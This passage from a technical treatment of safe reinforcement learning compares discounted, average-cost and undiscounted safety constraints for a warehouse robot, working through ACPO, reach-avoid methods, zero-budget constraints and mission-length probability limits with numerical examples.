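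The dissertation repeats word for word the claim in *ACPO* that discounting favours policies that are safe only in the short term. Agnihotri and colleagues offer this as motivation without proving it, though the two warehouse routes show that such policies exist. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, cite *ACPO* for the related point that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on average cost. They argue that averages directly describe tasks that continue without resets, such as running a wireless transmitter with minimal power while keeping average delay below a limit.

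Once the robot's behaviour has settled into its long-run pattern, the average limit also bounds the probability of an unsafe step over any period. The expected number of unsafe steps in any N steps is N × J_c, so the probability of at least one is at most N × l. To keep that probability below 1% in any hour, the designer needs l = 2.8 × 10^−7.

### The limit as γ approaches 1

For a fixed policy with discounted cost J_γ, the normalised cost tends to the average cost:

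lim (1 − γ) J_γ(π) = J_c(π) as γ → 1.

As γ approaches 1, the weights become more equal, until no finite stretch of the run has a noticeable share of the total. Agnihotri and colleagues state the result for processes that are ergodic and unichain. In an ergodic process, the robot can get from any state to any other under every policy, and it doesn't return to states on a fixed cycle. Unichain is a weaker condition, which requires only that each policy has a single group of states where the robot can end up for good, though it may pass through others first.

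Even without these conditions, the equality holds in a finite MDP for each starting state under any fixed policy that depends only on the current state. The extra conditions make the average the same from every starting state, so a single number describes the policy.

How close γ must be to 1 for the normalised discounted cost to approximate the average cost depends on the policy. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step from step 500 onwards, its average cost is 1. Its normalised discounted cost is 0.0066 at γ = 0.99, 0.61 at γ = 0.999 and 0.95 at γ = 0.9999. It comes within 1% of the average only at about γ = 0.99998, where the effective horizon is 100 times the delay.

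No single γ is close enough to 1 for every policy. Suppose a robot fails with a small constant hazard and incurs a cost of 1 at every step afterwards. Its long-run average cost is 1, however small the hazard. But even at γ = 0.99998, its policy meets a 1% limit on normalised discounted cost if the robot takes an average of six days to fail. Raising γ therefore gives the right answer only for policies whose harm appears within the new horizon.

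Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, compares the two criteria by keeping the discount fixed and calculating the normalised discounted value from step k onwards as k increases. If this value and the ordinary average both converge, their limits are equal. The result holds for any sequence of bounded rewards or costs, and for any discount weights that have a finite sum and never increase.

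For the robot that becomes unsafe at step 500, the normalised discounted cost is 0.0066 when measured from step 0. Measured from step 500 or any later step, it is 1, the same as the robot's average cost. The two criteria disagree because the discounted constraint applies only at the start. The short horizon alone would not make them disagree permanently.

For geometric discounting, Hutter proves that if the far-future discounted value converges, the average must converge too, but the average can converge when the discounted value does not. Suppose a robot is unsafe for one step, safe for two, unsafe for three, safe for four, and so on. Its average cost tends to 0.5, but its discounted cost swings between almost 0 at the start of a long safe stretch and almost 1 at the start of a long unsafe one. A limit of 0.5 on average cost would accept this robot even when its unsafe stretches last for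 days.

### Early harm and late harm

The same robot can satisfy one criterion and violate the other. The table uses γ = 0.99 and normalises the discounted cost so that both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Pattern of cost | Normalised discounted cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step from step 500 onwards | 0.0066 | 1 |
| 1 per step for the first ten steps, then nothing | 0.096 | 0 |
| 1 per step from step 500 to the end of the first hour, then nothing | 0.0066 | 0 |
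| 0.025 at every step | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With a limit of 0.05, the first robot satisfies the discounted constraint but violates the average constraint, and the second robot does the opposite. The two constraints are equivalent for a robot with a constant cost.

A limit on the average would accept the second robot even if it were unsafe for its whole first year instead of one second, because the average would still be zero as long as it was safe ever after. Hutter calls it an "obvious fact (and problem)" that no finite initial part of a run affects the average. Early harm is common in practice, since new machines have manufacturing defects and a robot may have to work out its location each time it is switched on. If the owner restarts the robot every eight hours, ten unsafe steps per shift give an average of 3.5 × 10^−5 when the model includes the restarts and zero when it leaves them out.

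Imposing both limits rules out the first two robots but still allows the third, which is unsafe for 35,500 consecutive steps. This unsafe period starts too late to exceed the discounted limit and is too short to exceed the average limit. To exclude the third robot, the designer has to limit the cost over a period of about an hour.

### One-off failures

A one-off failure adds 1 to the total cost of a run, so it adds at most 1/N to the average over N steps. This tends to zero as N grows, whatever the probability of failure. Every policy therefore satisfies the constraint, even with l = 0.

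The fall on route A ends the robot's reward, so that route's average reward is 0, compared with 0.9 for the safe route B. A designer who maximises average reward therefore gets route B without any constraint. But in the variant where an overloaded shelf collapses on a worker at step 500 and the robot carries on, route A has an average reward of 1 and an average cost of 0. Route A is then the optimal policy under an average-cost limit, as it is under the discounted one.

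The designer can instead charge 1 for every step after the failure. In a run that fails at step τ, the share of steps with a cost is (N − τ)/N, which tends to 1. In a run that never fails it is always 0. The average cost is therefore the probability that the robot ever fails:

J_c(π) = P(τ < ∞).

Long-run average cost is meaningful, but it equals 1 under any constant hazard above zero. A robot that fails after 16.5 minutes on average and one that fails after 3,000 years both have an average cost of 1, so both violate any limit below 1. If failure also ends the reward, both have an average reward of zero, so the criterion can't rank them. A discounted constraint with γ = 0.99 distinguishes them, with costs of 0.01 and about 10^−10.

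Another option is to put repair or replacement into the model. If a new robot takes over after each failure and each failure costs 1, the average cost is

1 / (mean time to failure + mean repair time),

with both times in steps. This is the number of failures per step, and it suits an owner who runs many robots and can replace the broken ones. With a mean time to failure of 9,901 steps and instant replacement, it comes to 3.6 failures an hour. If each repair takes ten minutes, the figure falls to 2.3 an hour, although the robot is no safer while it works. The designer should therefore count failures per hour of operation and leave out the time in the workshop. The method also treats a failure as something that can recur, which is accurate for broken robots and for accidents across a fleet, but doesn't give the probability that a particular robot ever kills someone.

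### The ACPO experiments

Agnihotri and colleagues needed a new algorithm because the guarantee behind Constrained Policy Optimization becomes uninformative as γ approaches 1. The guarantee limits how much worse a new policy can be than the old one, but its error term contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so it grows without bound even after normalisation.

ACPO, short for Average-Constrained Policy Optimization, replaces the discounted value of a state with its bias, the total expected cost from that state in excess of the long-run average:

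V(s) = E[Σ (c_t − J_c)], starting from state s.

A state from which the robot will have 50 more contacts than usual has a bias of about 50, whether the contacts come in 10 steps or in 800. The algorithm estimates the bias with a neural network, so its estimate of distant harm is only as accurate as the network.

At each update, ACPO looks for the best small policy change whose predicted average cost is within the limit. Agnihotri and colleagues bound how far an update can exceed the limit. The bound depends on how quickly the process forgets its starting point, which they measure by the eigenvalues λ of the transition matrix other than the one equal to 1. They show in a lemma that a small policy change shifts the long-run share of time spent in each state by at most (1 − λ)^(−1/2) times the average change in the robot's choices. They set this factor using the policy under which the process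 forgets its starting point most slowly.

This lemma fails in a simple case. Suppose a robot switches between a clear zone and a hazardous one with probability 0.005 per step in each direction, so it spends half of its time in each. Here λ = 0.99 and the factor is 10. Now suppose the robot uses one in 1,000 of its decisions in the clear zone to drive straight into the hazardous one. The average change in its choices is 0.0005, so the lemma allows a shift of at most 0.5 percentage points, but the share of time in the hazardous zone rises from 50% to 54.5%. An older bound uses Kemeny's constant, a measure of how long the process takes to reach a typical state. That constant is about 101 here, which is large enough for the older bound to hold. The proof of ACPO's bound on violations uses the faulty lemma, so the proof doesn't hold as written. The error is largest for slow processes, where an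 average limit is most useful. The algorithm may still work well, since in practice it relies on approximations and a line search that shrinks an update until the estimated cost is acceptable.

The 2024 experiments use simulated tasks. In the Gather tasks, a point mass or a four-legged "ant" robot collects green balls and avoids red ones. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights, and in Bottleneck, it controls vehicles in merging traffic. The baselines designed for discounted problems, including Constrained Policy Optimization, used γ = 0.999. Agnihotri and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 steps, repeated every experiment five times, and evaluated the policies on 1,000-step runs.

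ACPO earned 52.5% more average reward than Constrained Policy Optimization on Point-Gather and 41.1% more on Ant-Gather, and kept the cost close to the limit on both. On Grid and Bottleneck it had more violations, which Agnihotri and colleagues attribute to the complex behaviour these tasks require.

These gains are in reward, so they support ACPO as an optimiser more than they support the claim about safety. The evaluation runs were also too short to test that claim. At γ = 0.999 the baselines' effective horizon is 1,000 steps, the same length as an evaluation run, so even the last step of a run has 37% of the full weight. The baselines' constraints therefore gave substantial weight to any harm that the evaluation could measure. The evaluation would not have detected a baseline policy that became dangerous at step 5,000.

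### What learning algorithms can guarantee

Theoretical work on average-cost constraints has advanced quickly since then. It usually measures two totals over T steps of learning: regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy within the limit, and violation, which is the cost above the limit. If total violation grows more slowly than T, the average violation per step tends to zero.

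The results depend on which states the robot can reach from which others. Most early guarantees assume an ergodic process. Recent papers assume only that the process is weakly communicating. In such a process, the robot can get from any state in a core group to any other by choosing the right policy, and under every policy it eventually leaves the states outside that group for good. All ergodic and unichain processes are weakly communicating.

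Yu, Baek and Lee prove in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) that such problems have no duality gap if they are finite and at least one policy satisfies the limit. The usual proof doesn't work, because the long-run shares of time that policies can achieve no longer form a convex set. For example, a robot's best plan might be to spend half its time in each of two aisles and none travelling between them. It can get arbitrarily close to this by switching aisles less and less often, but if it never switches, it stays in one aisle. Yu and colleagues show that only points on the boundary of the set are missing, so the best achievable value is unchanged.

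They use this result to design an algorithm whose regret and violation both grow as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. It applies to linear problems, in which known features of each state and action determine the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. The best earlier bound for an efficient algorithm in this setting was T^(3/4).

The method in the state-augmentation paper by Yu, Bae and Lee achieves a √T rate for problems with finitely many states and actions. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Like *Sauté RL*, the method adds a running account of past costs to the robot's state, but it has no discount factor to inflate an unused budget. Its penalty for further violations rises as the overspend grows and then levels off, whereas the one in *Sauté RL* is infinite.

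For the warehouse robot, the three rates would give the following totals, if every constant in the bounds were 1:

| Growth of total violation | After an hour | After a year | Violation per step after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) | 2,600 | 2.4 million | 0.0075 |
| T^(2/3) | 1,100 | 460,000 | 0.0015 |
| √T | 190 | 18,000 | 0.00006 |

The average tends to zero in each row, but the total keeps growing. The constants are also large. The √T bound includes a factor of S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 states and 5 actions, this factor is 50,000, so the bound is weaker than the trivial limit of one violation per step until the robot has run for about eight years. The algorithm did much better in simulation. Averaged over ten trials, its violation grew more slowly than T within 32,000 steps, while the violation of two older algorithms grew in proportion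 to T.

The bounds also allow safe periods to offset unsafe ones, because the violation is a signed sum. Suppose the limit is 0.025 and the robot goes a whole day without an unsafe step. It can then be unsafe continuously for 37 minutes before its total exceeds the allowance. The √T algorithm imposes no penalty while the total is below the allowance.

Several assumptions would be hard to check on a real robot. The √T result requires the designer to know in advance the cost of every action and a margin by which some policy stays inside the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a lower bound on the samples needed by a learner that can sample the outcome of any action in any state and must find a nearly optimal policy that strictly meets the limit. In the hardest weakly communicating problems, the number of samples must grow at least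 as 1/(ε²ζ²), where ε is the permitted loss of reward and ζ is the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the bound. If costs can't be negative, the margin can't exceed the limit itself, so with a limit of 10^−4, 1/ζ² is at least 10^8. The bound describes only the hardest problems, so some problems with such a small margin will need fewer samples.

The guarantees are weaker still for general policy classes, which include neural networks. According to Yu, Bae and Lee, these guarantees assume an ergodic or unichain process and contain approximation errors that can grow in proportion to T. If the constraint violation grows that fast, its average over time does not shrink to zero.

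None of these guarantees covers the failures that matter most, which are the irreversible ones. If the robot can avoid driving off the loading dock but can't get back up once it has fallen, the process isn't weakly communicating, because no policy leads from the failed state back to the others. Yu and colleagues leave open whether their duality result extends to such processes. Learning is also harder in these processes, because a robot that has to try an action to discover its effects may get only one attempt. Hutter gives losing an arm as an example of an irreversible event that makes the real world non-ergodic.

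## Can safety for all time be required without discounting?

A designer can require safety for all time without discounting, but this is useful only if the robot can work without any risk of failure. If every working step carries even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, no policy that keeps the robot working can meet the requirement, and trial and error cannot establish whether such a hazard exists. With an exact model and no noise, a designer can sometimes prove safety for all time. Otherwise, it is more practical to limit the probability of failure during a mission of stated length.

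### The probability of never failing

The undiscounted target is P(τ = ∞), the probability that the robot never enters an unsafe state. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* writes it as the expected value of an infinite product with one factor per step, equal to 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it isn't. A single unsafe step makes the whole product zero, however late it comes. If V(s) is the probability of never failing from state s onwards, then

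V(s) = 0 if s is unsafe,

V(s) = E[V(next)] if s is safe.

Like the undiscounted equation for the robot parked in its charging bay, this recursion is generally not a contraction. If the robot can't fail, V = 1 in every state and V = 0 in every state both satisfy it. If the robot has a constant failure hazard h, the recursion becomes V = (1 − h)V, which shrinks errors but has V = 0 as its only solution.

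A designer can still approach the right answer by starting from V = 1 in every state. After n applications, V(s) is the probability that the first n steps are all safe, which falls towards P(τ = ∞) as n grows. But it is hard to know when to stop. With a hazard of 10^−9 per step, V is still 0.999 after a million applications and 0.37 after a billion, although the true value is 0. A designer who stops once V has almost stopped changing would conclude that the robot is nearly certain to stay safe for ever.

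In the paper's discounted version, the second line becomes V(s) = (1 − γ) + γE[V(next)], and the factor γ makes the recursion a contraction. The only solution for the robot that can't fail is then V = 1, which is correct.

For any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches P(τ = ∞) as γ approaches 1. As with average cost, however, when the hazard is small, γ must be extremely close to 1 for the two to be close. With h = 10^−9, the discounted value is still 0.5 when 1 − γ is 10^−9, and it falls to 0.01 only when 1 − γ is about 10^−11. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, that is an effective horizon of 317 years.

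The paper's algorithm trains a separate safety policy and estimates how likely the robot is to stay safe if that policy takes over after the next action. When the estimate for a proposed action falls below 1 − δ, the safety policy chooses the action instead. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, this kept the number of unsafe steps per episode close to zero. Because the episodes were finite, the result can't show whether the robot would stay safe forever.

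### A hazard of one in a billion

The following table compares robots with constant hazards, again at ten steps a second.

| Failure hazard per step | Probability of never failing | Discounted failure cost at γ = 0.99 | Probability of failure in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^−9 | 0 | 10^−7 | 0.03% |
| 10^−6 | 0 | 0.0001 | 25% |
| 10^−4 | 0 | 0.0099 | over 99.99% |

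P(τ = ∞) is 1 when the hazard is zero and 0 for any positive hazard, whether the robot fails every three years on average or every 17 minutes. The discounted cost and the shift probability change gradually with the hazard, so a tiny error in the hazard has only a tiny effect on them.

P(τ = ∞) lies strictly between 0 and 1 when the hazard fades quickly enough, for example because the robot stops working. Suppose the hazard is 10^−9 per step while the robot works and zero while it is parked, and the designer requires P(τ = ∞) ≥ 0.99. The robot can then work for a total of 11.6 days before it must park permanently. The all-time safety requirement therefore limits the robot's total working time, although the designer never chose a limit.

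### What a learner can guarantee

The drop from 1 to 0 also prevents learning from experience. Suppose a robot must choose one of two aisles to work in permanently. One aisle is perfectly safe and the other has a small hazard, but the robot doesn't know which is which. It may first take N trial steps, divided between the aisles as it likes.

If the hazard is 0.1/N per step, the robot has at least a 90% chance of seeing no failure during the trial. If it sees none, it has no evidence about which aisle is dangerous. Whatever rule it uses to choose, it will choose wrongly at least 40% of the time for at least one arrangement of the aisles. A wrong choice reduces the probability of never failing from 1 to 0. With N = 100 million, or 116 days of trials, the hazard is 10^−9. A longer trial doesn't solve the problem, because the same argument works with a smaller hazard.

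*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves a general result of this kind. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for conditions on whole runs, such as "always stay out of the unsafe area" or "eventually reach the charging bay". A condition has a finite horizon if a fixed number of initial steps always settles whether it holds. The standard of success is "probably approximately correct" learning, which requires the learner to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, within a bound on the number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

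The theorem has two parts:

1. No infinite-horizon LTL formula is learnable in this sense.
2. Every finite-horizon LTL formula is.

The proof constructs two families of MDPs as counterexamples for each infinite-horizon formula. The theorem applies to "never enter an unsafe state" because that formula has an infinite horizon. Limiting the requirement to the first 288,000 steps gives it a finite horizon, which makes it learnable.

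The negative result applies to learners that must succeed in every MDP without prior knowledge of the probabilities, so a designer who knows more can do better. If an engineer can establish that an aisle's hazard is either zero or at least 10^−6 per step, then 4.6 million steps without a failure, a little over five days, rule out the hazardous case with 99% confidence. But that lower limit has to come from knowledge of the machine and the building, because trial data can't supply it.

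The best argument for discounting a safety constraint is that it lets a learner ignore the distant future with a known error, because everything after step n can change the discounted cost of a one-off failure by at most γ^(n+1). In the 116-day example with γ = 0.99, choosing the wrong aisle increases that cost by only 10^−7, so a learner can be wrong about the hazard and still be almost optimal. But a finite mission also limits how many steps matter, so this isn't a reason to prefer discounting to a finite mission.

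### The worst margin along a path

Some methods discount a safety margin instead of a cost. Let g(s) be a robot's margin in state s, such as its distance in metres from the nearest obstacle, with negative values for failure. The robot is safe for all time if the smallest margin along its path is not negative. Control theorists use this approach, called reachability analysis, to find the states from which a controller can keep a machine safe. Exact methods usually divide the state space into a grid, which limits them to about five continuous variables.

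Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to learn an approximate solution instead. For safety alone they give an update that Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), max V(s′)},

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the robot's actions. With γ = 1, V(s) is the smallest margin on the best available path. For γ < 1, Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. If it ends now, only the present margin counts, and if it continues, a smaller margin later on replaces the present one. Neither the minimum nor the maximum can increase the difference between two guesses, so the factor γ makes the update a contraction.

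But a positive V doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose the robot is committed to a route on which its margin is 1 metre until it falls off a loading dock, and −1 metre from then on. With k steps to go before the fall, V = 1 − 2γ^k. At γ = 0.99, V is 0.987 when the fall is 500 steps away, and it doesn't become negative until 68 steps remain, about seven seconds before the fall. At γ = 0.999, it becomes negative with 692 steps remaining. As γ approaches 1, V becomes negative earlier, until it is negative along the whole route.

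How the robot uses V also matters. Suppose the last turn-off is 230 steps before the edge. A controller that maximises V will take the turn-off, because V is 1 on the safe route and only 0.8 on the route to the edge. But a filter that intervenes only when V is negative will let the robot drive past it, and by the time V is negative the robot can no longer avoid the fall.

The warning time also depends on how the designer measures the margin. If a fall counts as −100 metres instead of −1, V drops below zero 459 steps before the edge instead of 68. A narrow passage can even hide the fall. If the robot starts with a margin of 0.5 metres and then has a margin of 1 metre until it falls at step 500, V at the start is exactly 0.5, the same as if it never fell. If the episode really ended at random, the average of the smallest margin up to the end would be 0.49. The update loses this difference because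 it compares the present margin with an average of future margins, so the random-end interpretation is only approximate here.

Hsu and colleagues extend the update to tasks in which the robot has to reach a target without failing on the way. Let l(s) be positive when the robot is at the target. With the signs of the original reversed, so that positive values are good, their equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{l(s), g(s)} + γ min{g(s), max{l(s), max V(s′)}}.

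Here the early ending has the opposite effect. If the episode ends before the robot reaches the target, the robot hasn't completed its task, so discounting makes V too pessimistic. Hsu and colleagues prove that the robot can safely reach the target from every state the discounted method accepts. Under mild technical assumptions, the set of accepted states grows towards the full set of such states as γ approaches 1. They point out that the safety-only version has no such guarantee.

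In the charging bay example, discounting makes the method reject safe robots, rather than accept doomed ones as it did at the loading dock. Suppose l is −1 until the robot reaches the bay and 1 once it is there, and the robot's margin to obstacles is always 1. At γ = 0.99, the method accepts a robot up to 68 steps from the bay and rejects one further away, even if the way is clear. Rejecting a safe robot reduces productivity, but accepting a doomed one can kill someone, so a designer who has to discount would do better to require that the robot reach a safe place than that it merely survive.

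The guarantee applies to the exact solution of the equation. When a neural network learns the solution, Hsu and colleagues treat the learned policy as untrusted and add a supervisor that, before the robot acts, uses a model to predict what will happen.

### A budget of exactly zero

When the budget is exactly zero, discounting has no effect on which policies satisfy the constraint. A failure at any finite step has a positive discounted cost, so E[γ^τ] = 0 only if the robot fails with probability zero.

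Wagner and colleagues use this in SB-TRPO, a method designed for cases where any failure is catastrophic. They want a policy that never enters an unsafe state, but instead require its discounted cost to be zero so they can use standard optimisation methods. They state that zero discounted cost implies no violations. The two requirements are equivalent, because a run without violations also has no cost to discount.

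Their method also addresses a weakness of Constrained Policy Optimization. Suppose a parcel lies at the end of an aisle where one careless turn causes a collision. The untrained robot enters the aisle in 20% of runs and sometimes makes the careless turn. Under a zero budget, Constrained Policy Optimization reduces cost as fast as it can. In Wagner and colleagues' example, this means it never increases the probability of entering the aisle. The robot therefore collects the parcel in at most 20% of runs, although it could learn to turn carefully and collect it every time.

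SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible with a small policy change, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. With β = 1, it reduces to Constrained Policy Optimization. Wagner and colleagues prove that in a finite MDP, an idealised version of the update converges to the lowest achievable discounted cost and, if β is below 1, to the highest reward among policies with that cost. When a policy with zero cost exists, the idealised update converges to a policy that never fails.

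However, if every policy carries a small hazard, no policy has zero cost and the discount factor matters again. Suppose the robot has only two options. One has a 1% chance of immediate failure and is safe afterwards, while the other leads to a certain fall at step 500. At γ = 0.99 their discounted costs are 0.01 and 0.0066, so the update converges to the certain fall. A designer who sets a zero budget should therefore check that the final cost is zero. If it isn't, the best policy under the discounted criterion may be much worse over a long run.

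This is difficult to check with a learned estimate. With γ = 0.99, a neural network that estimates E[γ^τ] with an error of 0.001 can't distinguish a robot that never fails from one that is certain to fail at step 688, because 0.99^688 is 0.00099. Raising γ to 0.999 moves that point to step 6,905, or about 11.5 minutes, if the network's error stays the same. Without discounting, the same error in the estimated probability of failure over a fixed period would be only 0.1 percentage points, regardless of when the failure occurred in that period.

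### Proving safety from a known model

With a known model, a computer can check in finite time that a machine can stay safe for all time. Yun, Li and Azizan start from a small "base set" of states around a stable operating point in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They prove that a simple controller can keep the machine in this set forever. Any state from which the machine can reach the base set without failing is therefore also safe for all time.

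To make as many states as possible safe in this way, Yun and colleagues use a discount factor β to train a backup policy that drives the machine into the base set. With deterministic dynamics, the discounted value is β^N if the backup policy reaches the base set safely after N steps, and 0 if it never does. The undiscounted value is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. They prove that discounting preserves the feasible set, since the discounted value is positive exactly when the undiscounted value is 1.

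This resembles the zero-budget result, since in both cases multiplying by a positive weight can't turn a nonzero number into zero. But Yun and colleagues' theorem concerns reaching a safe set before failing and depends on deterministic dynamics. With noise, a positive discounted value shows only that safe arrival is possible. At β = 0.99, for example, a value of 0.5 could mean certain arrival after 69 steps, or a 50% chance of reaching the base set almost immediately and a 50% chance of failing.

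Small errors also remain a problem. If a learned value has an error of 0.001, it can't be used to tell arrival after 688 steps from no arrival. Yun and colleagues avoid relying on the learned value for safety. While the machine operates, their method uses the known dynamics to calculate where the backup policy would take it over a fixed period. The method then changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep a safe route to the base set available. If the model is exact and the machine starts in a state from which the backup works, this guarantees safety for any task policy, even an untrained one.

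Yun and colleagues compared methods on two simulated tasks, in which a vehicle and a quadrotor had to follow paths designed to leave the safe area. They trained each method with ten random seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes per seed. Their method was safe in every episode of both tasks, while Constrained Policy Optimization was safe in 64% of the vehicle episodes and 70% of the quadrotor episodes. When they removed the safety layer from the trained quadrotor policy, no episode was safe. The quadrotor's safety therefore comes from the layer, and the discounted training mainly enlarges the area in which it can operate.

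The guarantee depends on the model, so the method suits machines with well-understood mechanics. It is harder to apply to a warehouse where people may step out from behind a shelf, since no equation predicts when they will. The largest system in the experiments had ten state variables.

### A limit for a stated mission

When some hazard is unavoidable, the designer can limit the probability of failure over a mission that ends at a stated step N:

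P(τ ≤ N) ≤ δ.

Without discounting, every step of the mission counts equally. For the warehouse robot, an eight-hour shift is 288,000 steps, so a 1% limit per shift allows a constant hazard of about 3.5 × 10^−8 per step, or roughly one failure in 100 shifts. At that rate, the robot would have a 92% chance of failing at least once over 250 shifts, but the owner can see that the limit covers only one shift and can set a stricter limit.

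The calculation is also simple when the model is known. The designer starts from V = 1 and applies the undiscounted recursion once for each step of the mission. Because the recursion stops after a fixed number of steps, it doesn't need to be a contraction. However, the best action may depend on how much time is left. Near the end, the robot may also put itself in a position from which it will fail just after the mission. The designer can prevent this by requiring the robot to finish somewhere safe, such as its charging bay.

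Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, study this constraint for agents that learn without a model. They compare it with the more cautious substitute that limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. For example, if a robot that hits a shelf always stays stuck for 50 unsafe steps, the substitute limits the probability of a collision to δ/50.

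Chen and colleagues bound the reward that this extra caution can cost. Let R be the best reward under the probability limit and R′ the best reward under the substitute. If the class of policies is flexible enough to represent any policy, then

R′ ≤ R ≤ R′ + λδN/(N + 1).

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the substitute constraint, written as a limit on the average share of safe steps. It measures how much reward the designer would gain by relaxing that limit slightly. The possible loss is therefore small when safety requires giving up little reward, and it is zero at δ = 0, where the two constraints are the same.

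A designer can also remove the difference by recording in the robot's state whether it has already failed and counting only the first failure. An ordinary CMDP with a fixed length and no discount can then express a limit on the probability of failure.

Learning with such a limit is harder. A simple estimate of how each action affects safety gives credit to every action in an episode if the whole episode was safe, and to none otherwise. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that estimates based on whole episodes vary so much from one episode to the next that learning is slow and sometimes fails on long tasks. Methods that count unsafe steps separately have less variance but are biased.

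Chen and Paternain propose a compromise based on windows of consecutive steps. A window counts as safe only if every step in it is safe, and the expected number of unsafe windows must be at most δ. This constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps when each window is one step long, and the probability of failure when a single window covers the whole mission. They prove that every window length in between also guarantees the required probability of safety.

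Windows of intermediate length can be much stricter than either extreme, because they overlap. Suppose a robot on a 1,000-step mission with δ = 1% takes at most one unsafe step per run, always near the middle. With windows of one step or 1,000 steps, up to 1% of runs may contain the unsafe step. With windows of ten steps, the unsafe step makes ten windows unsafe, so only 0.1% of runs may contain it. With windows of 500 steps, only about 0.002% may.

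The algorithm avoids this extra strictness. After each step, it adds a bonus of λ to the reward if every step in the latest window was safe. It then adjusts λ by recording whether each whole episode was safe and comparing the result with 1 − δ. The window length therefore affects only how the agent learns which actions were dangerous. Chen and Paternain tested the method on six simulated driving and rolling tasks and report a better balance of reward and safety than with either extreme. The designer still has to choose the window length. If the underlying learning algorithm discounts the bonuses, the agent will again be penalized too little for an early action that causes a failure late in the mission, even though λ responds to the true share of safe missions.

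## Can the assumed lifetime be made to match the real one?

A designer can choose γ to give the assumed lifetime the right average length, but the match is exact only in a few situations. For the warehouse robot, a mean life of one year requires a γ of about 1 − 3 × 10^−9, which is far closer to 1 than most learning algorithms can handle. Tightening the budget is easier, but it doesn't guard against delayed failures.

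### When the discount is literally right

A discounted constraint correctly describes a real deployment if the task ends with a constant probability of 1 − γ at each step, the agent cannot influence when it ends, and no harm can occur afterward. A robot in a warehouse that might close on any day for business reasons comes close to meeting these conditions, provided the robot is parked safely when the warehouse closes.

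Boutilier and colleagues give breakdowns as their example of a process that stops at a fixed rate. Electronic faults can fit this description fairly well, but mechanical faults fit it less well because wear makes them more frequent with age, and a robot that brakes hard wears out sooner. A breakdown can also cause harm, since a robot whose brakes fail at full speed makes no more decisions but may still hit someone.

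Scheduled retirement doesn't depend on the robot's behaviour, but its probability isn't constant over time. If the owner scraps every robot after exactly one year, every collision before then should count in full, as in any task of fixed length.

Suppose a technician inspects a robot at random times and restores it to its original condition. Bearing wear from before an inspection can't cause a failure after it, so a discount that matches the time between inspections is right for wear. But the robot goes back to work and can fail before the next inspection. If inspections average one a day and the budget allows a 1% chance of failure between them, the chance of at least one failure in a year can reach 97%.

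The discount is most misleading when the owner replaces each robot with a copy that runs the same policy, because a worker in the aisle still faces the same danger. If robots last a year on average and the owner uses the policy for ten years, the worker meets about ten robots, and a 1% risk from each adds up to nearly 10%. The relevant lifetime is then how long the policy stays in use, not how long each machine lasts. The machine's own lifetime matters only for harm that builds up inside it, such as bearing wear, since a replacement starts with new parts.

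### Choosing γ from a lifetime

Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, derive discounting from a random lifetime and then use the lifetime to choose γ. Their example is a process with hourly steps that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years contain 175,200 hours, so

γ^175,200 = 0.7, which gives γ = 0.7^(1/175,200) ≈ 0.99999796.

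The hazard 1 − γ is about 2.04 × 10^−6 per hour, which gives a mean life of about 56 years. The mean is so much longer than 20 years because geometric lifetimes vary widely. A tenth of such processes would stop within six years, and half would last more than about 39 years. If a designer instead takes "a 20-year life" to mean an average of 20 years, 1 − γ is 5.7 × 10^−6 per hour, and only 37% of processes last 20 years.

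Reinhardt and colleagues conclude that engineering applications need discount factors very close to 1, but their example, a simplified energy store, uses γ = 0.99. If each step lasted an hour, the store's assumed mean lifetime would be about four days.

The required γ depends on both the lifetime and the length of a step. The table shows the hazard and how many applications of the Bellman operator it may take to cut the error in a value estimate a hundredfold.

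| Mean life | 1 − γ at ten steps a second | Applications needed | 1 − γ at one step an hour | Applications needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.2 × 10^−6 | 4 million | 0.042 | 108 |
| One year | 3.2 × 10^−9 | 1.5 billion | 1.1 × 10^−4 | 40,000 |
| 20 years | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 29 billion | 5.7 × 10^−6 | 810,000 |

At γ = 0.99 the corresponding number is 459. Besides converging slowly, the estimate can accumulate errors. If every update has the same small error ε, the estimate can be wrong by ε/(1 − γ). With a mean lifetime of one year at ten steps a second, an error of 10⁻⁹ per update can shift the estimated probability of failure by about 0.3.

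Computer arithmetic also limits the assumed lifetime. Neural networks often use 32-bit numbers, in which the largest value below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10^−8. Used as γ, this value gives the warehouse robot a mean life of 19 days. A γ of 1 − 3.2 × 10^−9 rounds to exactly 1, so the program would run without discounting and lose the contraction.

A designer might get around these difficulties by using a model with hourly steps, as in the hourly columns, for slow changes such as wear and battery condition. Steering would need a separate, faster model because a robot can't steer only once an hour. For the hourly model, the designer would have to estimate the probability of failure within each hour from the fast model or from operating records.

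### Tightening the budget or raising γ

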